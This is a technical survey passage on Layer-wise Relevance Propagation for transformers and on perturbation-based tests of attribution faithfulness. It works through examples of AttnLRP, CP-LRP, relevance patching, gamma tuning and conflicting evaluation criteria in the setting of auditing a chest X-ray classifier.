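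### Attention, normalisation and gates

Each patch or word piece is a token, which the network represents as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three further lists from each token by ordinary weighted sums: a query, a key and a value. The score Z_ji measures how well the query of token j matches the key of token i. It is the sum of their products, component by component, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores for token j into positive weights that add up to 1:

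A_ji = exp(Z_ji) / Σ_k exp(Z_jk)

The output for token j is then a weighted average of the values:

O_j = Σ_i A_ji·V_i

A token can therefore affect the output through its value, which enters the average, and through its key, which influences the weight of every value.

The first difficulty is that gradient times input counts the value of a product twice. Take p = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3. The derivative with respect to a is 3, so gradient times input attributes 3 × 2 = 6 to a. It also attributes 6 to b, for a total of 12, although the output is 6. Attention multiplies queries by keys and then multiplies the resulting weights by values, so this doubling can happen twice in every layer. It also happens in the multiplicative gates of many newer language models, which multiply the output of one layer by that of another.

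Layer normalisation has the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If a token consists of the numbers 3 and 1, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the result is (1, −1). Any other pair with the larger number first gives the same result, so the derivatives are zero and gradient times input passes nothing back. With longer lists the derivatives needn't be zero, but the attributions still add up to zero, because doubling every number leaves the result unchanged. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this "relevance collapse".

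Early attempts, by Ding and others (2017) and Voita and others (2021), used the existing rules anyway. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that these versions could become numerically unstable at the softmax and did not conserve relevance in the products.

### Constant factors or an equal split

In 2022, Ali and others proposed treating the troublesome factors as constants. The backward pass keeps the attention weights and standard deviations that the network computed for this input, but handles them like fixed weights. In the normalisation example, the first result becomes (x1 − x2)/2, so the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct value of 1. Attention becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the values, and for one component of the output the rule is

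R(V_i) = Σ_j (A_ji·V_i / O_j)·R(O_j)

Later work calls this variant CP-LRP. It restores conservation, but all the relevance flows through the values, so the queries and keys get none, regardless of their role in directing attention.

Achtibat and colleagues object to this omission, and their own variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. The attention weight and the value each receive

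A_ji·V_i / (2·O_j)·R(O_j)

added up over all the outputs that the factor enters. The relevance of the weights must then pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses the slope of the softmax at the actual scores, which gives

R(Z_ji) = Z_ji·(R(A_ji) − A_ji·Σ_k R(A_jk))

Finally, each score's relevance is split equally between the query and the key.

For example, suppose a token that collects evidence for COVID-19 attends to two patches, one over the lung with a value of 4 and one over the marker with a value of 0. The attention scores are 2.10 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 3. The marker's value adds nothing to the output, but its presence lowers the lung's weight from 1 to 0.75. Masking the marker would raise the output to 4, so its leave-one-out effect is −1.

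CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 3 to the lung patch and 0 to the marker. AttnLRP first assigns 1.5 to the lung patch's value and 1.5 to its attention weight. The softmax rule then passes 2.10·(1.5 − 0.75·1.5) = 0.79 to the lung patch's score and 1·(0 − 0.25·1.5) = −0.375 to the marker's score. Half of each score's relevance goes to the same patch's key.

| | Lung patch | Marker patch | Attending token |
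|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.89 | −0.19 | 0.21 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The last entry comes from setting the query to zero, which makes the two weights equal and lowers the output to 2. AttnLRP gives the marker the right sign but greatly understates its effect. CP-LRP misses the effect completely, so an auditor can't treat a blank patch on a CP-LRP map as evidence that the patch had no influence on attention.

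AttnLRP has weaknesses of its own. In the example, its relevances add up to 1.91 rather than 3, because the straight-line approximation of the softmax has a constant term that absorbs the rest, much as a bias does. The softmax rule also measures each score from zero, although the attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 2 from both scores would leave the weights and the output unchanged, but the relevance of the marker's score would change from −0.375 to 0.375. This changes the map if the shift comes from something that all the tokens share, but if the shift comes from a bias in the layer below, that bias can absorb the change before it reaches the map.

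Achtibat and colleagues, who developed AttnLRP, report that it was more faithful than the alternatives they tested on vision transformers and on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. They measured faithfulness with perturbation tests, removing features in order of attribution and recording how the output changed.

### Same function, different map

An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives the same attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if their internal calculations differ. Gradient times input has this property because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks implementation invariance.

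Their example is y = x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the equal split gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product x1·x2, which is then split into 6 each for x1 and x2. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), x1 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 24 | 24 | 24 |

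Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so every leave-one-out effect is 24. The three effects add up to 72, so no conserving rule could match them. But a rule that treated the three-way product as a single operation could give each input 8, which would at least have the right proportions. You et al. similarly suggest applying LRP to larger blocks at once for attention, but they have not developed the idea. A comparable remedy already exists for convolutional networks. Batch normalisation, another rescaling step, caused the same kind of disagreement until users began merging it into a neighbouring layer before computing relevance.

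To test whether grouping matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two attention networks without a softmax. Both used the same weights and classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy, but they grouped the multiplication of queries, keys and values differently. The AttnLRP maps of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 where it should have been 1. Neither set of maps correlated much with the leave-one-out effects of the pixels (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference to the input, gave identical maps for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so removing the dependence on grouping did not make the maps faithful.

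In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore does not show how much grouping affects the maps of a standard language model. But it gives an auditor a reason to record the software version as well as the rules, because a developer can reorganise a network's calculations for speed without changing its outputs.

### Is leave-one-out the right reference?

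You and colleagues also compared the two variants in BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One data set (SST) contains single sentences and the other (IMDB) contains much longer reviews. For each text, they masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit and computed the correlation between these changes and the attributions. They also ran a perturbation test that removes tokens from least to most relevant and then in the reverse order. The test's score is the gap between the two results, and a larger gap is better.

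| | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: perturbation score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP correlates with leave-one-out effects much more strongly than AttnLRP does on SST, but hardly more strongly on IMDB. The paper's introduction describes CP-LRP as performing worse than AttnLRP on the perturbation tests. In the results, this is true only on SST, by a small margin, and CP-LRP performs better on IMDB. Overall, CP-LRP has a modest advantage in these results, which cover one model and one kind of task. Even its correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in the leave-one-out effects unexplained.

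The softmax rule probably explains AttnLRP's lower correlation with leave-one-out on SST. The rule relies on the slope at the actual scores, but masking a token removes its score altogether, which is a large change. When You and colleagues switched off the rule in one layer at a time, the correlation improved most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10. Keeping the rule could be better in earlier layers. Using different variants at different depths might therefore beat using either one throughout, but it would need tuning for each model, and the tuning would depend on leave-one-out being the right target.

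The IMDB results cast doubt on that. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gives a perturbation score of 3.14, less than half the score of either LRP variant. A long review probably expresses the same opinion several times, so removing one word changes little even if the words together decide the outcome. The two redundant traces of the hospital in the first section behaved the same way. You et al. likewise suspect that the longer texts contain more correlated features, and they acknowledge that masking may produce inputs unlike the model's training data.

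Leave-one-out is still the right reference when an auditor asks how an output would change without a particular token, provided there is an agreed way of removing the token. A relevance map that disagrees with it is wrong for that purpose. But low agreement with leave-one-out is only weak evidence against the map when the question is which tokens the decision depends on as a group.

### Relevance patching

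LRP can also assign relevance to parts inside the network. Here a more direct reference is available. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the activation of a single component with the activation it has on a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. This is a real intervention on the model, but it requires a separate run for every component. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

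estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt)·gradient

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient in this formula with an LRP coefficient, a component's relevance divided by its activation. They call the method relevance patching (RelP). Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

They tested it on a standard task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to" and should continue with "Tom". The second prompt swaps the roles of the two names, and the output measure is the difference between their logits. The test used 100 such pairs and eight language models. For each model, the researchers computed how well the estimates correlated with activation patching for three kinds of component: the attention outputs, the outputs of the fully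 connected layers (MLPs), and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Four of the models show the range of the results, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell:

| | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
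| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP correlated better with the true effects than attribution patching did in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, all except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The gain was most striking for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching was useless and RelP came close to the true effects. But RelP's correlations were much lower on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, at 0.549 to 0.622. In the GPT-2 family, its correlation for the residual stream also fell as the models got larger. It would be unwise to assume that RelP works as well on models many times larger.

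The result tests only some of LRP's rules. For GPT-2, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues held the normalisation factors and part of the activation function constant, and used LRP-0 for the weighted sums. For Qwen2 and Gemma2, they also halved the relevance at multiplicative gates. They used no special rule for attention. The gain over attribution patching in GPT-2 must therefore come from the treatment of normalisation and activation functions. It is good evidence for that treatment, but it doesn't test CP-LRP's constant attention weights or AttnLRP's softmax rule.

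A second experiment searched Pythia-70M, a very small language model, for small sets of internal features that make a verb agree with its subject. On 100 held-out examples, the sets selected by RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as those selected by Integrated Gradients, which needed more compute because it took ten steps per example.

These are among the strongest results for LRP in language models, because they compare its scores with the effects of interventions rather than with human judgements. But they validate only scores for internal components on narrow tasks built from templates, not input heatmaps in general. RelP multiplies its coefficient by the difference in activation between two prompts, so the user sets the point of comparison. A heatmap for a single text multiplies by the activation itself, which amounts to a comparison with zero. An auditor who can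 write a suitable second prompt is in a better position than one who has only a heatmap, and can check the most important components by patching them directly.

### Rules for every operation

Most LRP software needs rules for each type of layer, and new architectures keep introducing new types. Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that make up all the layers. Their program, DynamicLRP, works backward through the network's record of operations. If a rule needs a value that the software has discarded to save memory, DynamicLRP recomputes it from an earlier stored value. DynamicLRP could handle 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound.

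This coverage means that each operation has a rule, but the rule may not be a good one. On perturbation tests, DynamicLRP scored the same as AttnLRP on a vision transformer (1.46). On the language model LLaMA-3.2-1B it scored lower, with 3.18 against 3.73 for film reviews and 2.59 against 3.16 for Wikipedia text. Lee and colleagues suggest that their method spreads relevance more evenly over equally influential tokens, which ranking-based tests penalise. They may be right, but they would need another test to show it.

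In question answering with RoBERTa-large, the token that DynamicLRP rated most relevant lay inside the correct answer for 94% of questions, compared with 35% for Integrated Gradients. This score mainly measures plausibility, because a faithful attribution could just as well point to words outside the answer that led the model to it.

The rule for addition matters because a transformer adds every layer's output to the residual stream. For c = a + b, Lee and colleagues give a the share |a| / (|a| + |b|). This is the division by absolute size from Bach and colleagues' counterexample, and it gives a layer positive relevance even when the layer lowers the total. The result also depends on how the terms are grouped. For 3 − 2 + 1 with a relevance of 2, adding from the left gives the three terms 0.6, 0.4 and 1, while adding the last two first gives them 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Sums can therefore lack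 implementation invariance, as You and colleagues found for products.

### Tuning gamma for vision transformers

The gamma-rule, which enlarges positive contributions before dividing relevance, needs more care in transformers than in ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron with a negative sum outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on, but many transformer layers have no ReLU, so their neurons with negative sums do pass relevance on. For these neurons, the rule's denominator can be close to zero, which makes the shares of relevance very large and allows a small change in γ to reverse their signs. If the contributions are 3 and −4, the denominator is 3·(1 + γ) − 4, which is zero when γ is 1/3. The shares are −39 and 40 when γ is 0.3, and 21 and −20 when γ is 0.4.

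In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) identify this danger and derive a condition that prevents it. Gamma must exceed 1, and its square root must exceed the ratio of negative to positive contributions at every neuron that has any positive ones. For contributions of 3 and −4, gamma must therefore exceed 16/9. In tests on 1,000 photographs with three networks, including the vision transformer SwinV2-Tiny, faithfulness deteriorated when gamma was too low. In an example map from SwinV2-Tiny, a gamma of 10 was too low and 1,000 was appropriate.

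With gamma set to 1,000, the gamma-rule is practically the z-plus-rule, which discards negative contributions. An auditor who follows this advice gets a more stable map but can no longer rely on it to show evidence against a diagnosis.

"Gamma-rule, γ = 1" can also describe two different calculations. Binder and colleagues enlarge positive contributions, whereas Lee and colleagues enlarge positive weights. The two formulas give the same result in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because activations there are never negative. In a transformer, a positive weight and a negative activation make a negative contribution, which only the second formula enlarges.

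### Explaining a language model's mistakes

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Explaining why it preferred one answer to another requires comparing their logits, as with the chest X-ray classifier. Contrastive attribution does this by explaining the difference between two logits, such as the classifier's COVID-19 logit minus its pneumonia logit, so anything that raises both equally cancels out.

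In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach with AttnLRP to examine errors made by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (acting as an agent), MATH (mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming). They used four other language models to suggest which token in each answer was the first wrong one, and people checked the suggestions. They then looked for a replacement token that would let the model continue correctly.

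This selection excluded most errors. Clean pairs of tokens were available for 17.0% of the failures on GAIA2, about a fifth on IFEval and EvalPlus, and 40.7% on MATH. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that depend on a single token, and may not extend to those that build up over many steps.

For most of the selected cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the researchers judged that the input map alone showed what had gone wrong. Usually the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. In one case, the prompt forbade commas but Qwen3-0.6B used one. The word "commas" had no negative relevance for that choice, whereas it did have negative relevance in the larger Qwen3-4B. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced relevance through the layers. One was a wrong digit in the value of 1.0175 to the power of 20, presumably caused by the calculation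 and not by any particular word of the prompt.

These judgements came from reading the maps, so they are partly judgements of plausibility. A perturbation experiment provides stronger support, since masking about two of the most relevant tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from its error. The maps are therefore useful for finding words in a prompt to change. The relevance values are harder to interpret. AttnLRP does not conserve relevance, so a token's value is not an exact share of the logit difference. Special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text token, often receive very large relevance despite carrying no content, and Tan and colleagues exclude them before scaling the colours.

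Tan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models show genuine improvement, not reliance on spurious cues, needs more evidence. They base it on errors made by Qwen3-0.6B, where the larger models usually preferred the correct token and relevance in the instructions became more negative. But the method should produce negative relevance when a model favours the correct token, whatever the reason, so part of the shift follows from the change in the answer. A direct test would be to remove the instruction from the prompt and compare how much each model's preference changes.

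## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

No derivation singles out one propagation rule, so the case for an LRP map depends on tests. Most of the tests mentioned so far assume that if a map is faithful, removing the features with the highest relevance should change the output more than removing others. These tests work for any network and need no expert opinion about where the evidence should lie. But computing a score requires several choices, which can determine which map scores best.

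### From a ranking to a score

Bach and colleagues introduced the test as pixel flipping in 2015, and Samek and others extended it to regions of an image in 2017. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, describe the extended procedure:

1. Divide the image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by relevance.
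2. Replace the highest-ranked region with random values and record the new output for the same class.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the drops in output over all steps, and then over many images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image it is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. If the output falls steeply at the start, the area is large.

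The example network from the section on propagation rules, f = 2·h1 + h2, is small enough to test by hand. Its output is 5 at (2, 1), 1 without x1, 6 without x2 and 0 without either. Removing x1 first gives drops of 0, 4 and 5, so the AOPC is 3. Removing x2 first gives drops of 0, −1 and 5, so the AOPC is 1.33. A score of 3 means little by itself, because any output changes once enough of the input is gone. The natural comparison is the average score for a random order, which is 2.17 here.

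A tester can also remove the least relevant features first. If the map is good, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. Samek and others combine the two orders by computing the average gap between their perturbation curves, which they call the area between the curves. In the example, the outputs are 5, 6 and 0 for least relevant first and 5, 1 and 0 for most relevant first, so the average gap is 5/3, or about 1.67.

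*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the formulas for deletion and insertion, two further variants from Petsiuk and others. Deletion sets the most relevant pixels to zero first and measures the area under the output curve, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better.

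All of these tests use only the order of the features. Every LRP rule in the earlier results table for this network ranks x1 above x2, so every rule gets an AOPC of 3, even though LRP-0 gives x2 a relevance of −1 and the z-plus-rule gives it 1. An auditor therefore can't use a good score to determine whether a marker on a radiograph counted for or against the diagnosis, or whether the sizes of the relevances are right.

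### When either feature is enough

Redundant features, such as the two traces of the hospital in the first section, cause a deeper problem because removing them one at a time can miss their joint effect. For f = max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), both leave-one-out effects are 0, but removing both features lowers the output by 1.

No pair of relevance scores correctly predicts how this output changes when x1, x2 or both are removed. If both features get 0, the map is right about each single removal but wrong about the joint removal. If each gets 1/2, it is right about the joint removal but wrong about the single ones. If x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, the map is right about the joint removal and about x2, but it wrongly implies that the output needs x1. Minimizing the squared errors of the three predictions, weighted equally, gives each feature 1/3, which makes all three predictions wrong.

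When two inputs are equal, the relevance LRP-0 assigns to each depends on how a ReLU network computes their maximum. If the network computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU neuron is off, so all the relevance goes to x2. If it computes x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), all the relevance goes to x1. When one input is slightly larger, both versions assign all the relevance to that input. A map may therefore show only the hospital's marker even though the image compression alone would have produced almost the same output.

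With two features, no perturbation test can distinguish these maps, because both orders of removal give the same curve. Adding a weaker, independent feature makes the tests give conflicting results. An example is f = max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.4. In the table, deletion is the AOPC after all three removals, and insertion is the average output as the features are restored to an all-zero input. Higher is better for both.

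| Relevance of x1, x2, x3 | Order | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.4 (leave-one-out) | x3, x1, x2 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 (equal split) | x1, x2, x3 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 1, 0, 0.4 (one of the pair) | x1, x3, x2 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Random order, on average | | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The equal-split map does best on deletion because the output falls sharply only once both redundant features are gone. The map that assigns relevance to only one of the pair does best on insertion, because x1 alone restores most of the output, but it does worse than random on deletion. The other two maps do worse than random on insertion. If the test stops after one removal, the leave-one-out map does best, because x3 is the only feature whose removal has any effect on its own.

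Deletion and insertion are both reasonable tests. Deletion measures whether the model still produces the output without the top-ranked features, and insertion measures whether those features are enough to produce it. The two tests give different results when features are redundant.

### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to perturbation tests is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. If adding a grid of noisy or black squares to a radiograph lowers the output, the network may be reacting to the squares rather than to the loss of the evidence they cover.

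This can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a classifier adds 3 to its COVID-19 score when it detects the marker and ignores the lungs. No training image had a black square inside the chest, and the network happens to lower its score by 4 when one appears. The marker lies on a black background, so blacking it out creates nothing unusual and lowers the score by 3. Blacking out a lung patch lowers it by 4, and blacking out both lowers it by 7. A faithful map, which ranks the marker first, gets an AOPC of (0 + 3 + 7)/3 = 3.33, while an unfaithful map that ranks the lung patch first gets (0 + 4 + 7)/3 = 3.67.

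Replacing the lung patch with a black square changes the output, so the network is sensitive to that particular change to the patch. But the original radiograph had no black square in the chest, so the network's reaction to black squares played no part in the score that the map is supposed to explain.

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and reports which colour is the most common, which means the features that matter are known exactly. They then added channels that respond to any other colour and connected these at random to the part of the network that does the counting. Painting over a pixel with such a colour therefore has an unpredictable effect on the count. They conclude that conventional perturbation analysis is unreliable. Because they built this effect in, the experiment shows that it is possible, but not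 how large it is in a trained chest X-ray classifier.

The simplest way to reduce the problem is to replace pixels with a blurred version of the image, as the insertion test does. This avoids hard edges and black squares but removes only fine detail. A blurred marker is still a bright spot in the corner, so a network that relies only on the bright spot will barely change its output. The test would then give a poor score to a map that correctly highlights the marker.

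Inpainting fills the gap with new content that fits its surroundings. DeGrave and colleagues did this manually in their marker swap, using real markers as the new content. Automatic inpainting needs a second model, whose errors can affect the test's result. That model may also put back what the tester meant to remove. If it was trained on radiographs of sick patients, it could fill a gap in a diseased lung with diseased tissue.

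Retraining is a more thorough remedy. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and others proposed in 2019, the tester removes the top-ranked features from the images and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network is trained on images with these gaps, unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy. The drawback is that the tester must train a new network for every attribution method and every fraction of pixels removed.

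ROAR has a more serious drawback for an audit because it tests a retrained network instead of the original. Suppose the marker and the image compression both reveal the hospital, and the original classifier uses only the marker. A faithful map highlights the marker, but once the marker is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the compression and be just as accurate. The faithful map then scores no better than a map of irrelevant pixels. ROAR measures whether the removed features carry information about the label that the remaining ones lack. This matters when choosing features for a data set, but the auditor has to report on the classifier that the hospital will use.

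ROAD (remove and debias), by Rong and others (2022), keeps the original network, which takes far less computation than retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it harder for the network to detect where pixels are missing. This suits scattered pixels that still have intact neighbours, but in the middle of a large gap there is little to average, so the filling becomes a smooth patch much like a blur. The network also hasn't trained on images filled in this way.

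None of these remedies fully answers the objection, but they fail in different ways, so a map that beats a random order with several kinds of replacement has better support than a map that does so with only one. It also helps if the random order removes regions of the same size and shape as the map's order does, since the unfamiliarity of the altered inputs then affects both curves to a similar extent.

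### How LRP scores

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) benchmarks several LRP rules. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players route relevance through the network. The alpha-beta-rule is one outcome of this game, and changing the game gives new variants of the rule. The researchers compared these variants with existing methods on 565 photographs, using two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

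Their pixel-flipping test replaces pixels with the mean colour in 96 steps and averages the logit over the first fifth of the curve, so a lower score is better. For methods that can be tuned, the scores below use the settings that did best on faithfulness tests with 50 other photographs. The exception is the alpha-beta-rule, which has fixed settings (α = 2, β = 1). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

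| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-rule | 8.17 | 4.91 | 6.76 |
| Gamma-rule | 7.89 | 4.43 | 6.40 |
| Alpha-beta-rule | 9.49 | 4.71 | 6.97 |
| AttnLRP | | | 6.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.19 | 7.02 |
| DeepLIFT | 9.32 | 5.29 | |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.89 | 5.82 | 7.93 |
| Gradient | 10.96 | 5.91 | 8.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 6.15 | |

An LRP rule scores best on every network, though the alpha-beta-rule does worse than SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT on VGG-16. These results are good evidence that well-chosen LRP rules find pixels whose removal quickly lowers the network's output score. Three features of the test limit what else we can conclude from it.

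The software ranks pixels by the absolute size of their attribution, so a pixel with strongly negative relevance is among the first removed. If the map correctly marks that pixel as evidence against the class, removing it raises the logit and worsens the map's score. A good score is therefore not evidence that the signs in any LRP map are correct.

Second, removing scattered pixels favours detailed maps. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map and enlarges it, so it can't rank neighbouring pixels precisely. The benchmark also includes a selectivity test, which removes whole patches of 39 by 39 pixels until none are left. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's selectivity score is 5.64 and the epsilon-rule's is 5.49, whereas their pixel-flipping scores are 12.47 and 8.17. LRP may find the important pixels within each patch. But scattered holes may also disturb a network more than a few compact ones, in which case part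 of LRP's lead comes from how the removed pixels are arranged.

Third, the researchers tuned the methods unequally. They tried 30 settings of the gamma-rule on each convolutional network, three of SmoothGrad and one of Grad-CAM. This probably explains little of the larger gaps, but it could matter for the smaller ones.

### The best settings depend on the goal

The researchers chose each method's settings twice, once to maximise localisation (how well the map matches the outline of the object in the photograph) and once to optimise the pixel-flipping and selectivity scores. For the transformer, they repeated this on a second set of photographs, Pascal VOC.

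| | ε of the epsilon-rule: localisation | ε: faithfulness | γ of the gamma-rule: localisation | γ: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16, Pascal VOC | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The best ε is higher for faithfulness than for localisation on the convolutional networks, but lower on the transformer. The last two rows are for the same network but have different best values, so the best ε also depends on the images.

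Some of these differences are probably noise. On VGG-16, for example, an ε of 0.5 and an ε of 1 tied for localisation on the 50 photographs, and 0.5 was used because of a tie-breaking rule. On the test photographs, an ε of 1 put slightly more of the attribution inside the objects (64% against 61%). Switching from the localisation setting to the faithfulness setting also has little effect on faithfulness in some cases. With the gamma-rule, it improves the pixel-flipping score only from 4.53 to 4.43 on ResNet-50 and from 6.64 to 6.40 on the transformer.

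On VGG-16, however, the same switch improves the score from 10.07, which is worse than SmoothGrad's and DeepLIFT's, to 7.89, the best in the benchmark's table above. Besides having different γ values, the first setting uses the gamma-rule only in the convolutional layers, as part of a composite, while the second uses it throughout.

One new variant of the alpha-beta-rule, tuned for localisation on the transformer, put 71% of the attribution inside the objects, compared with 64% for the best existing methods. But it scored 7.48 on pixel-flipping, a test of faithfulness, which was worse than every LRP rule in the table. The researchers acknowledge that an attribution can match an object's outline without being faithful to the model. They prioritise localisation partly because outlines provide an external standard, whereas perturbation tests use images unlike the training data.

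Tuning for localisation would be a mistake for the auditor of the chest X-ray classifier because, like the lung-overlap scores in the first section, it would favour the setting that best hides a dependence on the marker.

Tuning with a perturbation test is more defensible and requires no annotations. The best published values changed with the network and the images, so the auditor can't just adopt them and would have to run the test on the new classifier, with radiographs like those it will receive. Once the score has been used to choose the values, it is no longer independent evidence for the map. To estimate it fairly, the auditor needs a second set of radiographs and preferably a different kind of replacement. Even then, a good score supports the ranking of regions on average, but doesn't guarantee the map of a particular patient or the sign of the marker's relevance. In the example network,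 that sign changed at γ = 0.5, and the best values in the benchmark lie both above and below that point.

### Choosing among criteria that disagree

Other faithfulness metrics also disagree with each other, as deletion and insertion do. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and others applied reliability tests from psychometrics to such metrics in 2020 and found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues also construct a case in which three criteria each select a different map. The input has four features, the output is 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

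Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output changes that an attribution map predicts and the actual changes, computed here by removing one feature at a time. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the two top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the drop when only those two remain.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
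|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first map gives every leave-one-out effect exactly, but keeping only its top two features produces an output of just 1. The last map ranks the two features with the smallest individual effects highest, and removing both lowers the output by 19. Adding a feature never lowers the output, so the example does not rely on an erratic network.

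Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for such conflicts. People may have rival concepts of faithfulness, they may measure the same quantity with different errors, or they may fill in a shared but incomplete concept in different ways. They argue for the third. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of scores can be interpreted as different claims about that behaviour. The claim may be that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce the output, or that the scores predict changes in the output, and each claim needs its own test.

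They therefore recommend choosing a criterion based on how the explanation will be used. The evaluator should state the explanation's claim, which altered inputs are relevant to it and how to combine the results. The evaluator should justify these choices by the explanation's form, governing rules and purpose, and report the justification with the score.

Their case study concerns US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5,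 so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either missed payments or inquiries. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use was misreported no reason to check it.

Leave-one-out effects would fix this case but fail in the opposite one, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears as a reason, as in the max example. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports a reference profile close to the borderline for approval, but they don't resolve how to treat joint effects.

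The recommendation is sound in that it rules out citing whichever score is highest and explains why a search for the one correct metric is likely to fail. But a stated purpose can often justify more than one criterion, as the lending case shows, so the evaluator should choose before seeing any results. The framework also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar images. All eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse use the network's output on altered inputs. Their analysis leaves out methods such as ROAR, which change the network itself.

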